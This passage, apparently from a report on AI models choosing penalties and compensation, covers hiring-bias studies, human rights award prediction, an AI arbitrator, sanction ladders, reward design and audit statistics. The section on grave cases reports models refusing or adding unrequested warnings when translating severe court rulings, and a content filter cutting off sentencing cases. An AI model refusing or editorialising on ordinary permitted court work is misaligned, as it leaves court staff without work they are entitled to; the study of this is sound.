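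The other topics were employment gaps, age in hiring, remote work and the use of AI in hiring, and none of the six concerned misconduct. A general opinion about managers of one sex is also poor evidence of how a model would treat a particular manager who had falsified a timesheet.

Much of the other workplace research is about hiring. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 on job candidates who each had one of 320 first names that signal race and gender. The models tended to prefer candidates with names typical of White women, and the salaries they recommended for equally qualified candidates differed by up to 5% between groups. *HireWatch* (2026) tested whether newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, comply with US employment law. In all 50,400 main trials, the model played a hiring manager.

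These hiring results don't show how models would handle discipline. An applicant has usually done nothing wrong, so hiring doesn't require a model to judge blame, weigh an excuse or match a penalty to an offence. A name might have less effect in a disciplinary case, because the file contains stronger evidence about the person. But it might have more effect if the model used it to guess whether an error on a timesheet was deliberate.

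### Fitting a remedy to loss and fault

Most private disputes end with compensation for the person who suffered the loss. A builder who leaves a roof leaking owes the cost of fixing it, and owes no more for having been rude. Punitive damages, which some countries allow for especially bad conduct, are an exception. Compensation is therefore proportionate when it fits the loss and each party's share of the fault.

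If a victim loses $100,000 and is 20% to blame, a proportional rule would award $80,000. But where the law bars recovery for anyone more than half at fault, a victim who is 50% to blame gets $50,000 and one who is 51% to blame gets nothing. A one-point error in judging fault can then cost the victim $50,000.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) examined these sharp jumps in the sum awarded, but with human mock jurors. After training on how shares of fault would be converted into money, the jurors divided fault for harmful AI output between the victim, the company that deployed the system and the system's user. A similar experiment with models would need to record their estimates of fault as well as the final sums, since a small difference in fault can cause a large difference in the sum.

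### Damages at the European Court of Human Rights

The largest test of awards, *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues, 2026), used 14,575 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. When a state has violated someone's rights, the Court can award money for suffering, humiliation and other harm that has no market price, but it has no published formula for setting the amount. The researchers gave models the facts, the rights violated and some economic data, and asked for the total award. The 2,897 test cases dated from December 2021 to March 2026.

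The table shows average absolute errors in euros for four of the models. For the last column, the models' input also included up to five similar earlier cases, with the awards in those cases and the Court's reasoning.

| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning with earlier cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 25,438 | 16,266 | 22,051 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 16,400 | 19,080 | 24,141 |
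| Qwen3.5-9B | 16,598 | 10,782 | 14,867 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 15,678 | 16,748 | 11,674 |

Always guessing the median award from the older cases, regardless of the facts, would have given an average error of €11,006. Among the language models, only Qwen3.5-9B with step-by-step reasoning had a lower error, and only slightly. CatBoost, a conventional statistical model trained on the older cases, had the lowest error, at €9,881.

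GPT-5.4 was clearly too generous to applicants when it answered directly, exceeding the Court's awards by at least €2,000 on average. Its average error was €25,438, compared with €11,713 from always guessing zero, which is also the average award in the test cases. As with the Chinese prison terms, low estimates can't account for more than the average award, so high estimates must account for at least €13,725 of the error. The same calculation is inconclusive for most of the other results.

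Three of the four models made larger errors when given earlier cases than with step-by-step reasoning alone, even though the cases should have shown them the Court's usual scale. This suggests that a few local examples would not reliably correct a model's severity, but the facts of human rights cases may vary more than those of ordinary thefts.

The models were also poor at ranking cases. A rank correlation of 1 means that a model put the awards in the same order as the Court, and 0 means no relationship. GPT-5.4 scored between 0.25 and 0.27 depending on the prompt, compared with 0.53 for CatBoost. Multiplying all of GPT-5.4's awards by the same factor would not bring them into line with the Court's, because their order would stay the same.

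The test's design caused part of the difficulty. The Court awarded nothing in about a third of the test cases, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the harm, such as an applicant's failure to claim any money. Pu and colleagues withheld the applicants' claims and the Court's reasoning about compensation, so the models often could not have known about such reasons. An agent built on MiniMax-M2.7, which could look up legal material and earlier cases, awarded an average of €21,977 in the cases where the Court gave nothing.

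Giving the two agents tested the claims and the reasoning roughly halved their errors, to about €8,800. A real adjudicator would see the claims but would have to work out the reasoning. Pu and colleagues added both together, so the result doesn't show how well the agents would do with the claims alone. A claimed sum can also anchor the answer, though it is partly relevant because it is a practical ceiling on the award in this Court.

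Cases with many applicants caused some of the largest errors. In one with 90 applicants, the Court awarded €12,500 in total and Qwen3.5-Plus predicted €450,000, or €5,000 each. In another, the Court awarded €7,500 to 195 applicants and the model predicted €1.5 million. These are serious errors in predicting the Court's awards, but €5,000 each is not obviously less fair as compensation than the €139 each that the Court's award comes to in the first case. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that the recorded awards may contain errors, particularly in cases like these, and that their study measures agreement with the Court's practice rather than justice.

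### Other experiments on sums of money

Models also did worst on amounts in a study of 100 Chinese civil cases, *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). The models wrote a judgment either directly from the facts or after a simulated trial with a model playing each party. Another model then compared the judgment with the real one on five criteria. Precision on amounts received the lowest score in every setting, ranging from 3.77 to 4.47 in the main comparison, compared with 5.26 to 5.96 for identifying who was liable.

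The simulated trial raised the score for amounts with all three judge models, but only from 4.45 to 4.47 with Kimi-K2.5. That model also graded the judgments, including its own. The scores don't show whether the sums were too high or too low.

Estimates with a small average error can still rank cases in the wrong order. In an example from *Optimizing Numerical Estimation and Operational Efficiency in the Legal Domain* (2024), GPT-4 estimated compensation for lost fingers in New Taiwan dollars. It gave 260,000 for a thumb and two fingers and 250,000 for a thumb and three fingers, when the true awards were the other way round. Its other three estimates were exactly right, so the average error over the five was only 4,000. But the person with the worse injury would have received less, which clearly violates ordinal proportionality.

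Less is known about how much a model's awards vary between runs. Pu and colleagues ran each model once per case, so they could not measure this variation. The wide range of Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards in Liu's discrimination case suggests that a single run can be far from typical. None of these experiments covered settlements or small claims.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

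In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to let a private arbitrator decide it instead of a court. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers such cases, launched an AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025. It handles only construction disputes between two parties who rely on documents alone, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Both parties must agree to use it.

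The parties first submit their claims and evidence and correct the system's summaries. The system then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties see the summaries but not the analysis or the draft award. A contractor could therefore correct a misunderstanding about the work but could not object to a miscalculated sum until the award was final.

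The arbitrator sees a complete draft before deciding, so a figure in it could anchor the decision. According to LawNext's *AAA Readies November Launch of AI Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes* (2025), arbitrators who helped test the system reviewed case materials 30% to 50% faster than usual. Their edits also feed back into the system. If arbitrators accept a slightly excessive sum because it looks reasonable, their approval could train the system to propose excessive sums again.

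The American Arbitration Association (AAA) advertises that its AI arbitrator cuts costs by 35% to 45% and delivers decisions 20% to 25% sooner. It was already quoting these figures in March 2026, when, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the system had yet to issue its first award. The figures must originally have come from trials or projections rather than completed cases. *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* (Simson, 2026) reported that month that many lawyers were reluctant to be the first to use the system.

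Neither of the AAA's descriptions compares the system's draft awards with those of human arbitrators. The AAA should be able to make this comparison. LawNext reports that the AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 of its construction awards and ran over 1,000 simulated cases based on completed disputes, whose real outcomes it presumably knows. Measuring how far the drafts fall above or below the real awards, separately for small and large claims, would show whether the drafts favour claimants, provided that the test cases were not among the training awards.

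A related product may influence payments without any arbitrator's review. The AAA's Resolution Simulator predicts an outcome from one party's submission, before that party has filed a case. The result isn't binding, but a company that gets a prediction of $200,000 may be unwilling to settle for much less, even though the prediction doesn't account for the other side's evidence.

Human review matters legally as well as practically. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian decision that set aside an arbitral award because of overreliance on AI, and raises the question of how anyone would detect such reliance in an award without obvious fabrications. An award can also be for the wrong amount even if the arbitrator reviewed it carefully.

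LawNext reports that the system will take on insurance cases next, and Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* says that the AAA expects it to expand eventually into consumer and employment law. Employment cases can depend on whether a dismissal was justified, so the system might then have to judge a penalty as well as calculate a loss.

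## How could proportionality be specified and trained?

Anyone who asks a model to choose a penalty has to give it a standard, either by writing one into the prompt or by training the model on examples. A written standard can be a points table, a ladder of sanctions, or general principles with reasons.

A points table, a ladder and a principle can give different answers. Suppose a user with a clean record deliberately posts a threat. A points table might assign six points for a threat, two for intention and none for the record, and prescribe a 30-day suspension for eight points. A ladder that counts violations would prescribe a warning, because this is the user's first. A principle might require the penalty to match the harm and the blame, which rules out a trivial response but leaves the length of the suspension open.

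### Points tables

A points table is the most precise way to specify ordinal proportionality, because offenders with the same facts get the same total and every aggravating fact adds a fixed amount. It works only if the model picks out the right facts and follows the rules on when they count.

Michigan's sentencing guidelines assign points for the offender's record and for features of the offence. In Criminal Defense Newsletter's *Using AI to score the Michigan sentencing guidelines* (2026), the sentencing consultant Anne Yantus tested four AI tools on an invented case. In it, a man on probation for stalking his ex-girlfriend shoots her dead in the street, and a friend who came with him wounds the man she was dating. The defendant pleads guilty to second-degree murder. The table shows some of the scores from three of the tools.

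| Variable | Correct score | Microsoft Copilot | ChatGPT | Google Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier low-severity felony | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Physical injury to a victim | 25 | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| Intent to kill | 25 | 25 | 100 | 25 |
| Pattern of crimes | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

No tool scored the whole case correctly. Gemini came close, but it gave five points for an old disorderly conduct conviction that case law excludes, and it left out the defendant's role as leader. The fourth tool, Westlaw CoCounsel, did not score the case and only listed variables that might apply.

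Almost all the wrong scores were too high. Copilot and ChatGPT gave 100 points for the victim's death, although the instructions rule this out, presumably because the murder conviction already accounts for the death. ChatGPT also gave 100 points for intent, which is impossible because that variable has no 100-point category. Ordinary software could reject an impossible score and add up the rest, but it couldn't decide whether a disorderly conduct conviction counts.

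Not all of these errors change the sentence, because a grid groups totals into bands and a wrong total can still fall in the right band. Yantus reported points rather than sentences and used only one case. She concluded that AI might be useful for checking a score a lawyer has already worked out, but not for working out the score in the first place.

In *Tasks over Application Manuals*, Soni, Murtaza and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, asking GPT-5 to calculate the offence level in 200 US federal cases. The offence level is a number from 1 to 43 that largely determines the recommended sentence. To calculate it, the model has to find the guideline for the statute the offender broke and start from that guideline's base level. It then has to add or subtract levels for the facts of the crime, combine the results if there are several charges (levels 30 and 29 might combine to 32), and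 apply any later reductions.

GPT-5 reached the exact level in at most 15.5% of cases, even with tools for looking up the relevant statutes and guidelines. It was off by an average of 2.3 to 3 levels, depending on the set-up. According to Soni and colleagues, a three-level change can add tens of months to the recommended range, and well over five years in the most serious cases. They didn't report whether the errors were mostly too high or too low.

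Of the failed federal cases, 25 were reviewed. In 16, GPT-5 had started from the wrong guideline or combined the charges wrongly. In five, it had missed a required element, such as a mandatory reduction, and in four it had stopped too early. Most failures therefore began with an error that carried through the later steps, a weakness of any standard with many dependent steps.

The reference levels are also open to dispute. Soni and colleagues took them from sentencing memoranda, the documents in which each side argues for a sentence, and used the government's where they could. Reviewers checked that the case documents supported each level, but a defence lawyer might have argued for a lower one. The strongest models of late 2026 are well ahead of GPT-5 and may do considerably better.

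### Ladders

A ladder is much easier to apply, since the model only has to choose a rung. Many platforms' ladders count violations and ignore how serious each one was. In their simulations of content moderation, Tessa and colleagues instead based sanctions on each post's harmfulness, ignoring the number of violations. They rated harmfulness from 0 to 1 and divided the scale into five equal bands. Posts up to 0.2 lead to no action. The next three bands lead to a warning, a demotion (showing the post to fewer people) and removal, in that order, and posts above 0.8 lead to a ban.

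A platform could let the seriousness of a post set the starting penalty and let repeated violations raise it by at most one level. A user who kept posting crude jokes would then move from warnings to demotions but never to a ban, while someone who posted a serious threat could be banned the first time.

A ladder's main weakness is at its boundaries. A platform would remove a post rated 0.79, but an author would lose their account over a post rated 0.81, though the difference may be only a rating error. Overlapping ranges, which Tessa and colleagues' method allows, would let the platform choose the milder action in doubtful cases. The ratings also have to measure what the ladder's designers intended, and models trained on descriptive labels tend to report too many violations.

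### Putting a price on a poor fit

A platform usually has goals besides fair sanctions, such as reducing abuse and keeping users active. Tessa and colleagues combine these goals into a single loss for their simulated moderator to minimize. An action adds no penalty to the loss if the violation falls within the range that fits the action. Otherwise, it adds a penalty equal to the squared distance from the violation to the nearest end of that range.

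Suppose a ban fits violations rated from 0.7 to 1.0, and a user commits a violation rated 0.4. The violation is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 below that range, so the penalty for a ban is 0.3² = 0.09. The moderator multiplies this penalty by a weight for proportionality. With a weight of 1, it will still choose the ban over a fitting action if the ban scores more than 0.09 higher on the platform's other goals. With a weight of 5, the ban has to score more than 5 × 0.09 = 0.45 higher.

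Squaring makes the penalty for small departures very low. A ban for a violation rated 0.65 is off by 0.05 and adds 0.0025, which is one thirty-sixth of the penalty for a ban when the violation is rated 0.4. This suits a scale with uncertain ratings, but it also means the moderator can be slightly too harsh on many users with little penalty.

The formula measures how far the violation is from the range, not how much the sanction hurts. In the simulations, removing a post rated 0.5 and banning the author of a post rated 0.7 both miss their ranges by 0.1, so each adds 0.01 to the penalty, even though the first user loses one post and the second loses an account. Multiplying the penalty by the burden of the sanction would correct this.

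The formula also treats leniency and harshness alike. Taking no action on a post rated 0.9 misses by 0.7 and adds 0.49. A platform that adopts it therefore accepts that a sanction can be disproportionately lenient, which some theorists dispute.

### Soft penalties and hard limits

Raising the weight makes this soft penalty act more like a hard limit, which would rule out the ban for a violation of 0.4 regardless of the benefit to the platform. In the simulations, higher weights kept the moderators closer to the prescribed ranges, but one still chose some actions outside them at the highest weights tested.

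Flexibility seems most useful when it allows leniency. One of Tessa and colleagues' moderators predicted the effects of each action before choosing. Under normal conditions it never banned anyone, although a ban was the only action that fitted posts rated above 0.8. Removing the worst possible post instead of banning its author added only 0.04 to the loss. This moderator's total loss was 0.080, compared with 0.315 for one that always applied the prescribed action. Planning ahead explains some of that difference, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leniency.

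Flexibility is harder to defend when it makes sanctions harsher. A second moderator adjusted its response to the state of the whole platform. In a simulated surge of harmful posts, it moved towards stronger actions for posts rated above 0.6, and its average penalty for disproportionate actions tripled from 0.004 to 0.012. A user could therefore get a harsher sanction for the same post because other people were behaving badly. This violates parity, though someone who punishes to deter might accept it.

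A platform could therefore combine a hard upper limit with a soft lower one. The moderator could never ban someone for a minor violation, but could respond to a grave one with less than a ban if that worked better. This is close to McLeod's view that sentencers should fix the upper limit before considering any future benefit. The evidence for combining the limits this way comes from simulated users with assumed reactions to each sanction, and none of the moderators was a language model.

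Someone also has to set the ranges and the weight. Tessa and colleagues treat these as value judgements that their method makes explicit but cannot settle, and their five equal bands look like a choice of convenience. A platform has a commercial interest in the goals that compete with proportionality, so it shouldn't set them alone. It could ask users or an outside panel which sanctions are acceptable for a set of example posts, derive the ranges from their answers, and publish the ranges and the weight. Publishing only the average penalty could hide an unjust ban, because one ban with a penalty of 0.09 among 99 fitting actions gives an average of 0.0009.

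### Principles with reasons

General principles avoid the need to write a rule for every case, and AI companies already use them to describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models contrasts clear rules and decision procedures with good judgement applied in context. In a post about the constitution, Anthropic says that the previous version was a list of standalone principles, and that the new one explains Anthropic's reasons so that models can apply broad principles in new situations. Anthropic accepts that specific rules can make a model's actions more predictable.

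OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Such general guidance can't settle how long a suspension for harassment should be, because a proportionate length depends partly on how the platform handles spam, threats and fraud. The platform has to supply that information.

A principle for sanctions might read: "Match the penalty to the harm done or risked and to how blameworthy the person was, because a penalty condemns the person who receives it." Including the reason helps in cases nobody foresaw. For example, a model that applied that reason would not punish someone for repeating a slur in order to report it, even if a table of penalty points listed the slur.

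Principles have two disadvantages. They leave the level of punishment open, so two models could apply the same principle faithfully, with one recommending a month and the other a year. Their wording can also have a large effect. Katz and Zamir found that changing "law" to "justice" made models disregard legal rules.

Penalties based on principles are also harder to appeal. With a points table, a user can argue that the two points for intention were a mistake and that six points should mean a shorter suspension. With a principle, the user can dispute the reasons but can't show how much a correction should change the penalty. It may work best for the model to use principles to judge how serious a wrong is, and then a published table or ladder to set the penalty.

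### Training on past sentences

Developers can also train a model to reproduce the sentences courts have given, instead of writing a standard. The Chinese sentencing system that Chen and colleagues published in February 2026 combines this training with access to written rules. The model first analyses the facts and lists the factors that affect the sentence, such as the sum stolen or a confession. When it lacks information, it searches one of four collections: statutes, legal books, about 10.7 million past judgments, or 200 local sentencing guidelines. It then resumes reasoning and gives a sentence in months.

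Training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and a reward makes the better ones more likely in future. Prison terms are divided into ten bands. For its sentence, the model gets 0.8 if it picks the same band as the court and nothing otherwise. The remaining 0.2 depends on its reasoning, with another language model, Qwen3-32B, grading whether the case facts support the factors it lists.

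A lucky guess at the right band therefore earns 0.8 even if its factors are worthless, while an answer with perfect factors and the wrong band earns 0.2. The reward also treats all wrong bands alike. If the court gave 8 months, a sentence of 10 months earns no more for its result than one of 15 years, although 15 years would be a gross injustice.

The trained model, which started from Qwen3-8B, chose the right band in 44% of cases in the first dataset and 46% in the second. Before this training, the same model with access to the same sources scored 29% and 28%. Ordinary fine-tuning on past cases scored 38% and 42%. A much simpler program that classifies cases by the words they contain scored 33% and 42%, matching fine-tuning on the second dataset. Much of the accuracy may therefore come from patterns that require little legal reasoning.

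The model did worse on the less common bands, and its accuracy was only about 31% when Chen and colleagues gave each band equal weight. Removing the reward for reasoning lowered accuracy by about two percentage points at the last checkpoint they compared, and restricting the searches to statutes lowered it by about three. The reasoning reward and the broader searches both seem to help modestly.

Three legal experts also rated the factors in 200 cases as a check on the grader, Qwen3-32B. Its grades had a correlation of 0.59 with theirs, close to the experts' correlation of 0.64 with one another. GPT-4o's correlation with the experts was only 0.32. Qwen3-32B is therefore nearly as good as an expert at this task, but experts agree only moderately about which factors a case supports.

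### Rewards for near misses

A reward that falls gradually as the model's sentence gets further from the court's would distinguish small errors from large ones. *JPO* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that shrinks exponentially as the ratio of the error to the court's sentence grows. With the paper's evaluation settings, an exact match scores 1. If the court gave 24 months, an answer of 12 months scores 0.22 and an answer of 48 months scores 0.05.

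This rewards an unsure model for guessing low. Suppose a model thinks it equally likely that the court gave 6 months or 24. Answering 6 scores 0.55 on average, while answering 24 scores 0.50, because overshooting a short sentence is a larger proportional error than undershooting a long one. A developer who wants to favor neither low nor high guesses could instead use the ratio between the model's sentence and the court's, so that guessing half the court's sentence scored the same as guessing double.

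A smaller part of the reward favours sentences typical for the charge. If past sentences for a crime averaged 36 months with a standard deviation of 12, an answer of 36 months would get the full amount and an answer of 60 would get only 14% of it. This discourages absurd answers, but it also pulls exceptionally grave and exceptionally minor cases towards the average, the fault Model Y had in the worked example. The pull should be weak, since this part makes up only about 6% of the total reward.

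The training brought models' sentences closer to the courts'. On recent Chinese cases, Qwen2.5-7B's average score for sentences rose from 0.21 to 0.42 after it learned from worked examples, and to 0.55 after reinforcement learning. At that score, its sentences were still off by at least 20% on average. Kang and colleagues call their rewards proxies for legal reasoning and warn that the court judgments may contain historical biases. They add that the model that wrote the worked examples knew the court's answer, so its reasoning may have justified that answer after the fact.

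### What courts did and what offenders deserved

The main objection to this kind of training is that it teaches a model what courts did, which may differ from what offenders deserved. Both systems treat the court's sentence as the right answer. If courts punished drug possession too harshly, the model would earn its highest reward by doing the same. It would also learn any bias in how courts sentenced different groups.

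Supporters could reply that people who draft sentencing guidelines also start from past practice. There is good reason to start there, since nobody can derive 18 months for a burglary from first principles, and existing sentences at least show how a country's penalties compare with one another.

However, drafters with the authority to do so can decide that the penalties for an offence are too high and set lower ones. If a model is rewarded for matching each past judgment, nobody makes that decision. The reply therefore works best if someone reviews the sentences before training. The reviewers could, for instance, remove an unjustified gap between men's and women's sentences and train the model on the corrected figures. They would have to justify each change, but could do so in public.

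### Rewards for fair reasoning

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and adjusts how much each of its answers counts. In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) had a model reason through the same case 32 times. A second, smaller model scored each step of the reasoning for fairness, and each answer's average score determined its weight in a vote.

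One example compares two lines of reasoning about whether a defendant is at high or low risk of reoffending. The first treats his race as neutral and scores 0.93. The second cites it as a risk factor and scores 0.70. At the researchers' usual setting, the first gets about 3.2 times the weight of the second. If 20 of the 32 answers were "high risk" with reasoning like the second, and 12 were "low risk" with reasoning like the first, a simple majority vote would give high risk but the weighted vote would give low risk.

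Hall and colleagues trained the scoring model on 255,000 reasoning steps that GPT-4o-mini had labelled as biased or unbiased. Its labels matched those of three of the researchers 75% of the time, while those three agreed with one another 88% of the time. The 75% is unimpressive because GPT-4o-mini labelled 79% of all steps unbiased, and a labeller that called every step unbiased might have done about as well.

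The method still reduced disparities in tasks that the scoring model had not seen in training. In predictions of reoffending, it shrank the gap between Black and white defendants in false alarms (people wrongly labelled high risk) by 25% to 75% with no loss of accuracy. In judgements of whether online comments were toxic, it reduced disparities by up to 40%. With another model, Mistral 7B, one measure of racial disparity in reoffending predictions was worse than under a simple majority vote, although a broader measure improved.

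The scoring model was sensitive to any mention of a group. It gave nearly the same score to an answer that mentioned a racial stereotype but based its decision on other facts (0.744) and to one that used the stereotype in its decision (0.745). A model whose answer mentioned a prejudice and explicitly rejected it could therefore lose as much weight as one whose answer relied on it.

These tasks were all classifications, so the method's effect on penalties is unknown. It could be adapted to sentencing by taking a weighted average of the recommended months. But it can only correct bias that appears in the reasoning, and in the study of defendants' sexual orientation, sentences differed even though no explanation mentioned orientation. It would also not correct a model that reasoned fairly but gave everyone twice the appropriate sentence.

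### Models that avoid grave cases

Training that makes models cautious can also interfere with sentencing, because the most serious cases contain the most disturbing facts. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) studied this at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, whose staff use language models to draft translations and summaries. The researchers chose 100 of the most severe passages from public criminal rulings, mostly about sexual offences, and asked five models to translate or summarise them in four languages.

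GPT-OSS 20B refused 15% of the summaries and 7% of the translations, and Llama 3.3 70B refused about 7% of each. The other three models almost never refused, but Gemma 4 added a warning or comment to 27% of its translations. Only Qwen3 32B neither refused nor added a warning or comment. The rates would be lower in routine work, since the researchers chose the hardest passages.

Llama refused 14% of translations into French but only 2% of those into German. Randomness between runs of the same request accounted for about a quarter of the variation in whether a model refused or added a warning.

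None of the tasks involved choosing a sentence, but similar refusals would matter in sentencing. In one set-up of the federal sentencing test, the text of a statute triggered the provider's content filter, which ended 35 of the 200 cases early. If models refuse most often in cases involving the gravest crimes, training data made from their answers would contain too few of those cases, and a model trained on it would have little basis for distinguishing grave crimes from the very worst.

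A model's comments on a case could also affect the severity of sanctions. One response opened by calling the passage a description of "a horrific act of sexual abuse", words the court had not used. Wuhrmann and colleagues warn that court staff may see such remarks as an attempt to influence their view of the case. The remark might also influence the model, since other models punished more often after reporting their feelings about an unfair act.

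A one-sentence instruction telling Llama that it was an assistant at the court roughly halved its refusals. Altering the model to remove its tendency to refuse ended the refusals with little effect on the quality of its work, but also made it much more willing to comply with harmful requests.

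## How could a model's sanctions be audited?

A model's recommended sanctions need to be checked whether its developer writes a standard into the prompt or trains it on past sentences. An auditor can give the model a planned set of cases and compare its answers with a benchmark and with one another. One well-designed set can cover level, slope, stability and equality.

### Fix the model and the prompt

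An audit's results apply only to the system tested, and the same model name may later refer to a different system. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked four models to invest in startups whose founders differed in gender, origin and university, and repeated the test a year later. By then, providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn another from the service Facchini had used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Providers promised at most six months' notice of such changes, while New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year.

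An auditor should store the model version, date, settings and full prompt with every answer, and repeat the audit when the version, settings or prompt changes. In their pain study, Young and Matthews counted invalid answers and checked whether they depended on the patient's identity. An auditor of sentencing should make the same check, because if a model refuses to sentence the most serious cases and the auditor drops those refusals, the results will cover only the milder cases.

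### Build families of cases

To measure slope, meaning how steeply sanctions rise with severity, the auditor needs sets of cases in which the same offence gets steadily worse. Each level of severity should have several wordings, because paraphrasing alone can change a model's decision. A panel of judges can then sentence every case independently to provide the benchmark and show how much the judges disagree.

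Suppose that 25 judges and a model sentence four burglaries. The figures below are invented, and all are in months.

| Burglary | Judges' average | Judges' standard deviation | Model's average | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden shed | 3 | 2 | 8 | +5 |
| Empty home | 10 | 5 | 14 | +4 |
| Occupied home | 24 | 9 | 26 | +2 |
| Occupied home, resident injured | 48 | 15 | 40 | −8 |

The average signed error is less than one month, so the model seems neither too harsh nor too lenient overall. It also ranks the four burglaries correctly. But its sentences are too close together. The slope on the logarithmic plot described earlier is about 0.59, which means that when the judges' sentence doubles, the model's rises by only about 50%.

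An error is easier to defend when the judges disagreed widely. The largest error, eight months, is only about half a standard deviation from the judges' average, so many of the judges would have given a similar sentence. The five-month error for the shed is two and a half standard deviations from the average, which makes it much harder to defend.

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Hu and colleagues add one month to every sentence before taking logarithms, which lets them include cases that end without prison. For a ladder of penalties, the auditor can count how many steps the model's choice is above or below the panel's.

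Comparing groups also requires signed errors, which show whether the model was too harsh or too lenient. Hu and colleagues give the example of a model that sentences men to 100 months and women to 200 when the courts gave both 150. The absolute error is 50 months for both groups, even though the model's sentences for women are twice as long.

### Repeat each case and swap one detail

Running the same prompt several times shows how much the model's answers vary by chance. Young and Matthews use the term "noise floor" for the share of repeated pairs that differ. If a model changes its decision in 15% of cases when the defendant's sex changes, and in 14% when nothing changes, the 15% is almost no evidence of bias. The direction of the changes could still be evidence of bias. Random changes should go both ways about equally often, so if nearly all the changes made women's sentences longer, the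 model would be treating women more harshly.

Next, the auditor changes one irrelevant detail at a time. Other details can easily change with it, as Vohra and Ravikiran show. When they reworded their instructions for a subset of job applications, Black applicants appeared to lose 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But the Black and White names in that subset were attached to different applications. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

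An audit that changes only the defendant's stated group would miss bias that works through facts linked to that group. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) tested four models on patient triage against a statistical model that had learned from the same 80 examples. The language models relied too much on group-linked facts that predicted nothing, and adjusted too little when those facts became predictive. A sentencing audit should therefore also vary details such as the defendant's neighbourhood.

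An audit also needs to change the order in which the penalties are listed. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, audited 12 models on questions about social stereotypes and moral dilemmas. Swapping two of the three options in a multiple-choice question changed between 0% and 72.6% of answers, depending on the model. They also recommend checking the probabilities behind an answer when they are available. Jev chose "unknown" for 99.5% of ambiguous questions, but the probability it gave to the other answers still favoured the stereotype. If a model can refer difficult cases to a human, its referrals might hide a bias in the same way.

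### How many cases are enough?

Suppose an auditor compares sentences for men and women using different cases for each group. Sentences have a standard deviation of 12 months, and the auditor wants to detect a gap of 2 months. The usual standard is 5% significance, which means a 5% chance of reporting a gap when none exists, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real 2-month gap. The number of cases in each group is

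2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (12 ÷ 2)² ≈ 565.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. Detecting a gap of one month instead of two would take four times as many cases, or about 2,260 per group.

Pairing greatly reduces this number. Most of the 12-month variation arises because some burglaries are worse than others. If the auditor gives the model the same burglary twice, once with a male defendant and once with a female defendant, subtracting one sentence from the other removes that variation. According to Young and Matthews, the smallest difference that a paired test can reliably detect is 2.80 × s ÷ √n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of pairs.

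The differences still vary because the model's bias may be larger in some cases than in others and because its answers change from run to run. Suppose the bias varies across cases with a standard deviation of 4 months, and run-to-run variation in the difference between two single answers has a standard deviation of 6 months. The combined standard deviation is √(4² + 6²), or about 7.2 months. Averaging several runs reduces only the run-to-run variation.

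| Runs of each version | Cases needed | Total answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 102 | 204 |
| 5 | about 46 | 460 |
| 20 | about 35 | 1,400 |
| Unlimited | about 32 | – |

With one run of each version, the auditor needs 204 answers instead of 1,130. Extra runs reduce the number of cases needed, but never below about 32. If running the model is the main expense, adding cases is a cheaper way to gain precision than adding runs, but it may not be if a panel of judges has to sentence each new case.

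Running one burglary case a thousand times would give a very precise estimate of the gap between groups for that case, but almost no information about the gap for another. Young and Matthews faced a mild form of this problem because part of their study used only six cases. Their test measures how unlikely the observed directions of the gaps would be if each gap were equally likely to favour either group. Six cases can produce 64 patterns, and in only two of them do all the gaps favour the same group, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03. That is too large to remain significant after correction for the seven comparisons they made. They would have needed at least nine cases to get a significant result, however many times they ran each one.

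### False alarms

The more details an auditor tests, the more gaps appear by chance. Hu and colleagues made 96 comparisons per model, and about 10 of those would be statistically significant even if the model were unbiased.

To check whether a model had too many to be luck, they used a binomial test, which they call a Bernoulli test. It treats each characteristic as a toss of a weighted coin with a 10% chance of a false alarm. The probability of at least *k* false alarms among *N* tests is

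P = Σ C(N, l) × τˡ × (1 − τ)ᴺ⁻ˡ, summed from l = k to N,

where τ is the significance threshold and C(N, l) is the number of ways to choose l tests from N.

With 96 tests and a threshold of 10%, the probability of at least 12 false alarms is about 25%, so the 12 significant results for LFM 40B could easily be due to chance. The probability of at least 19 is about 0.3%. The other 14 models tested at temperature 0 each had at least 19, which is why Hu and colleagues conclude that they were systematically biased.

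This calculation assumes the tests were independent, which they probably weren't. Hu and colleagues drew the cases for every characteristic from the same pool of judgments, and they often compared several values of a characteristic with the same reference group. If the sentences for that group happened to be unusually short, the sentences for every group compared with it would look too long.

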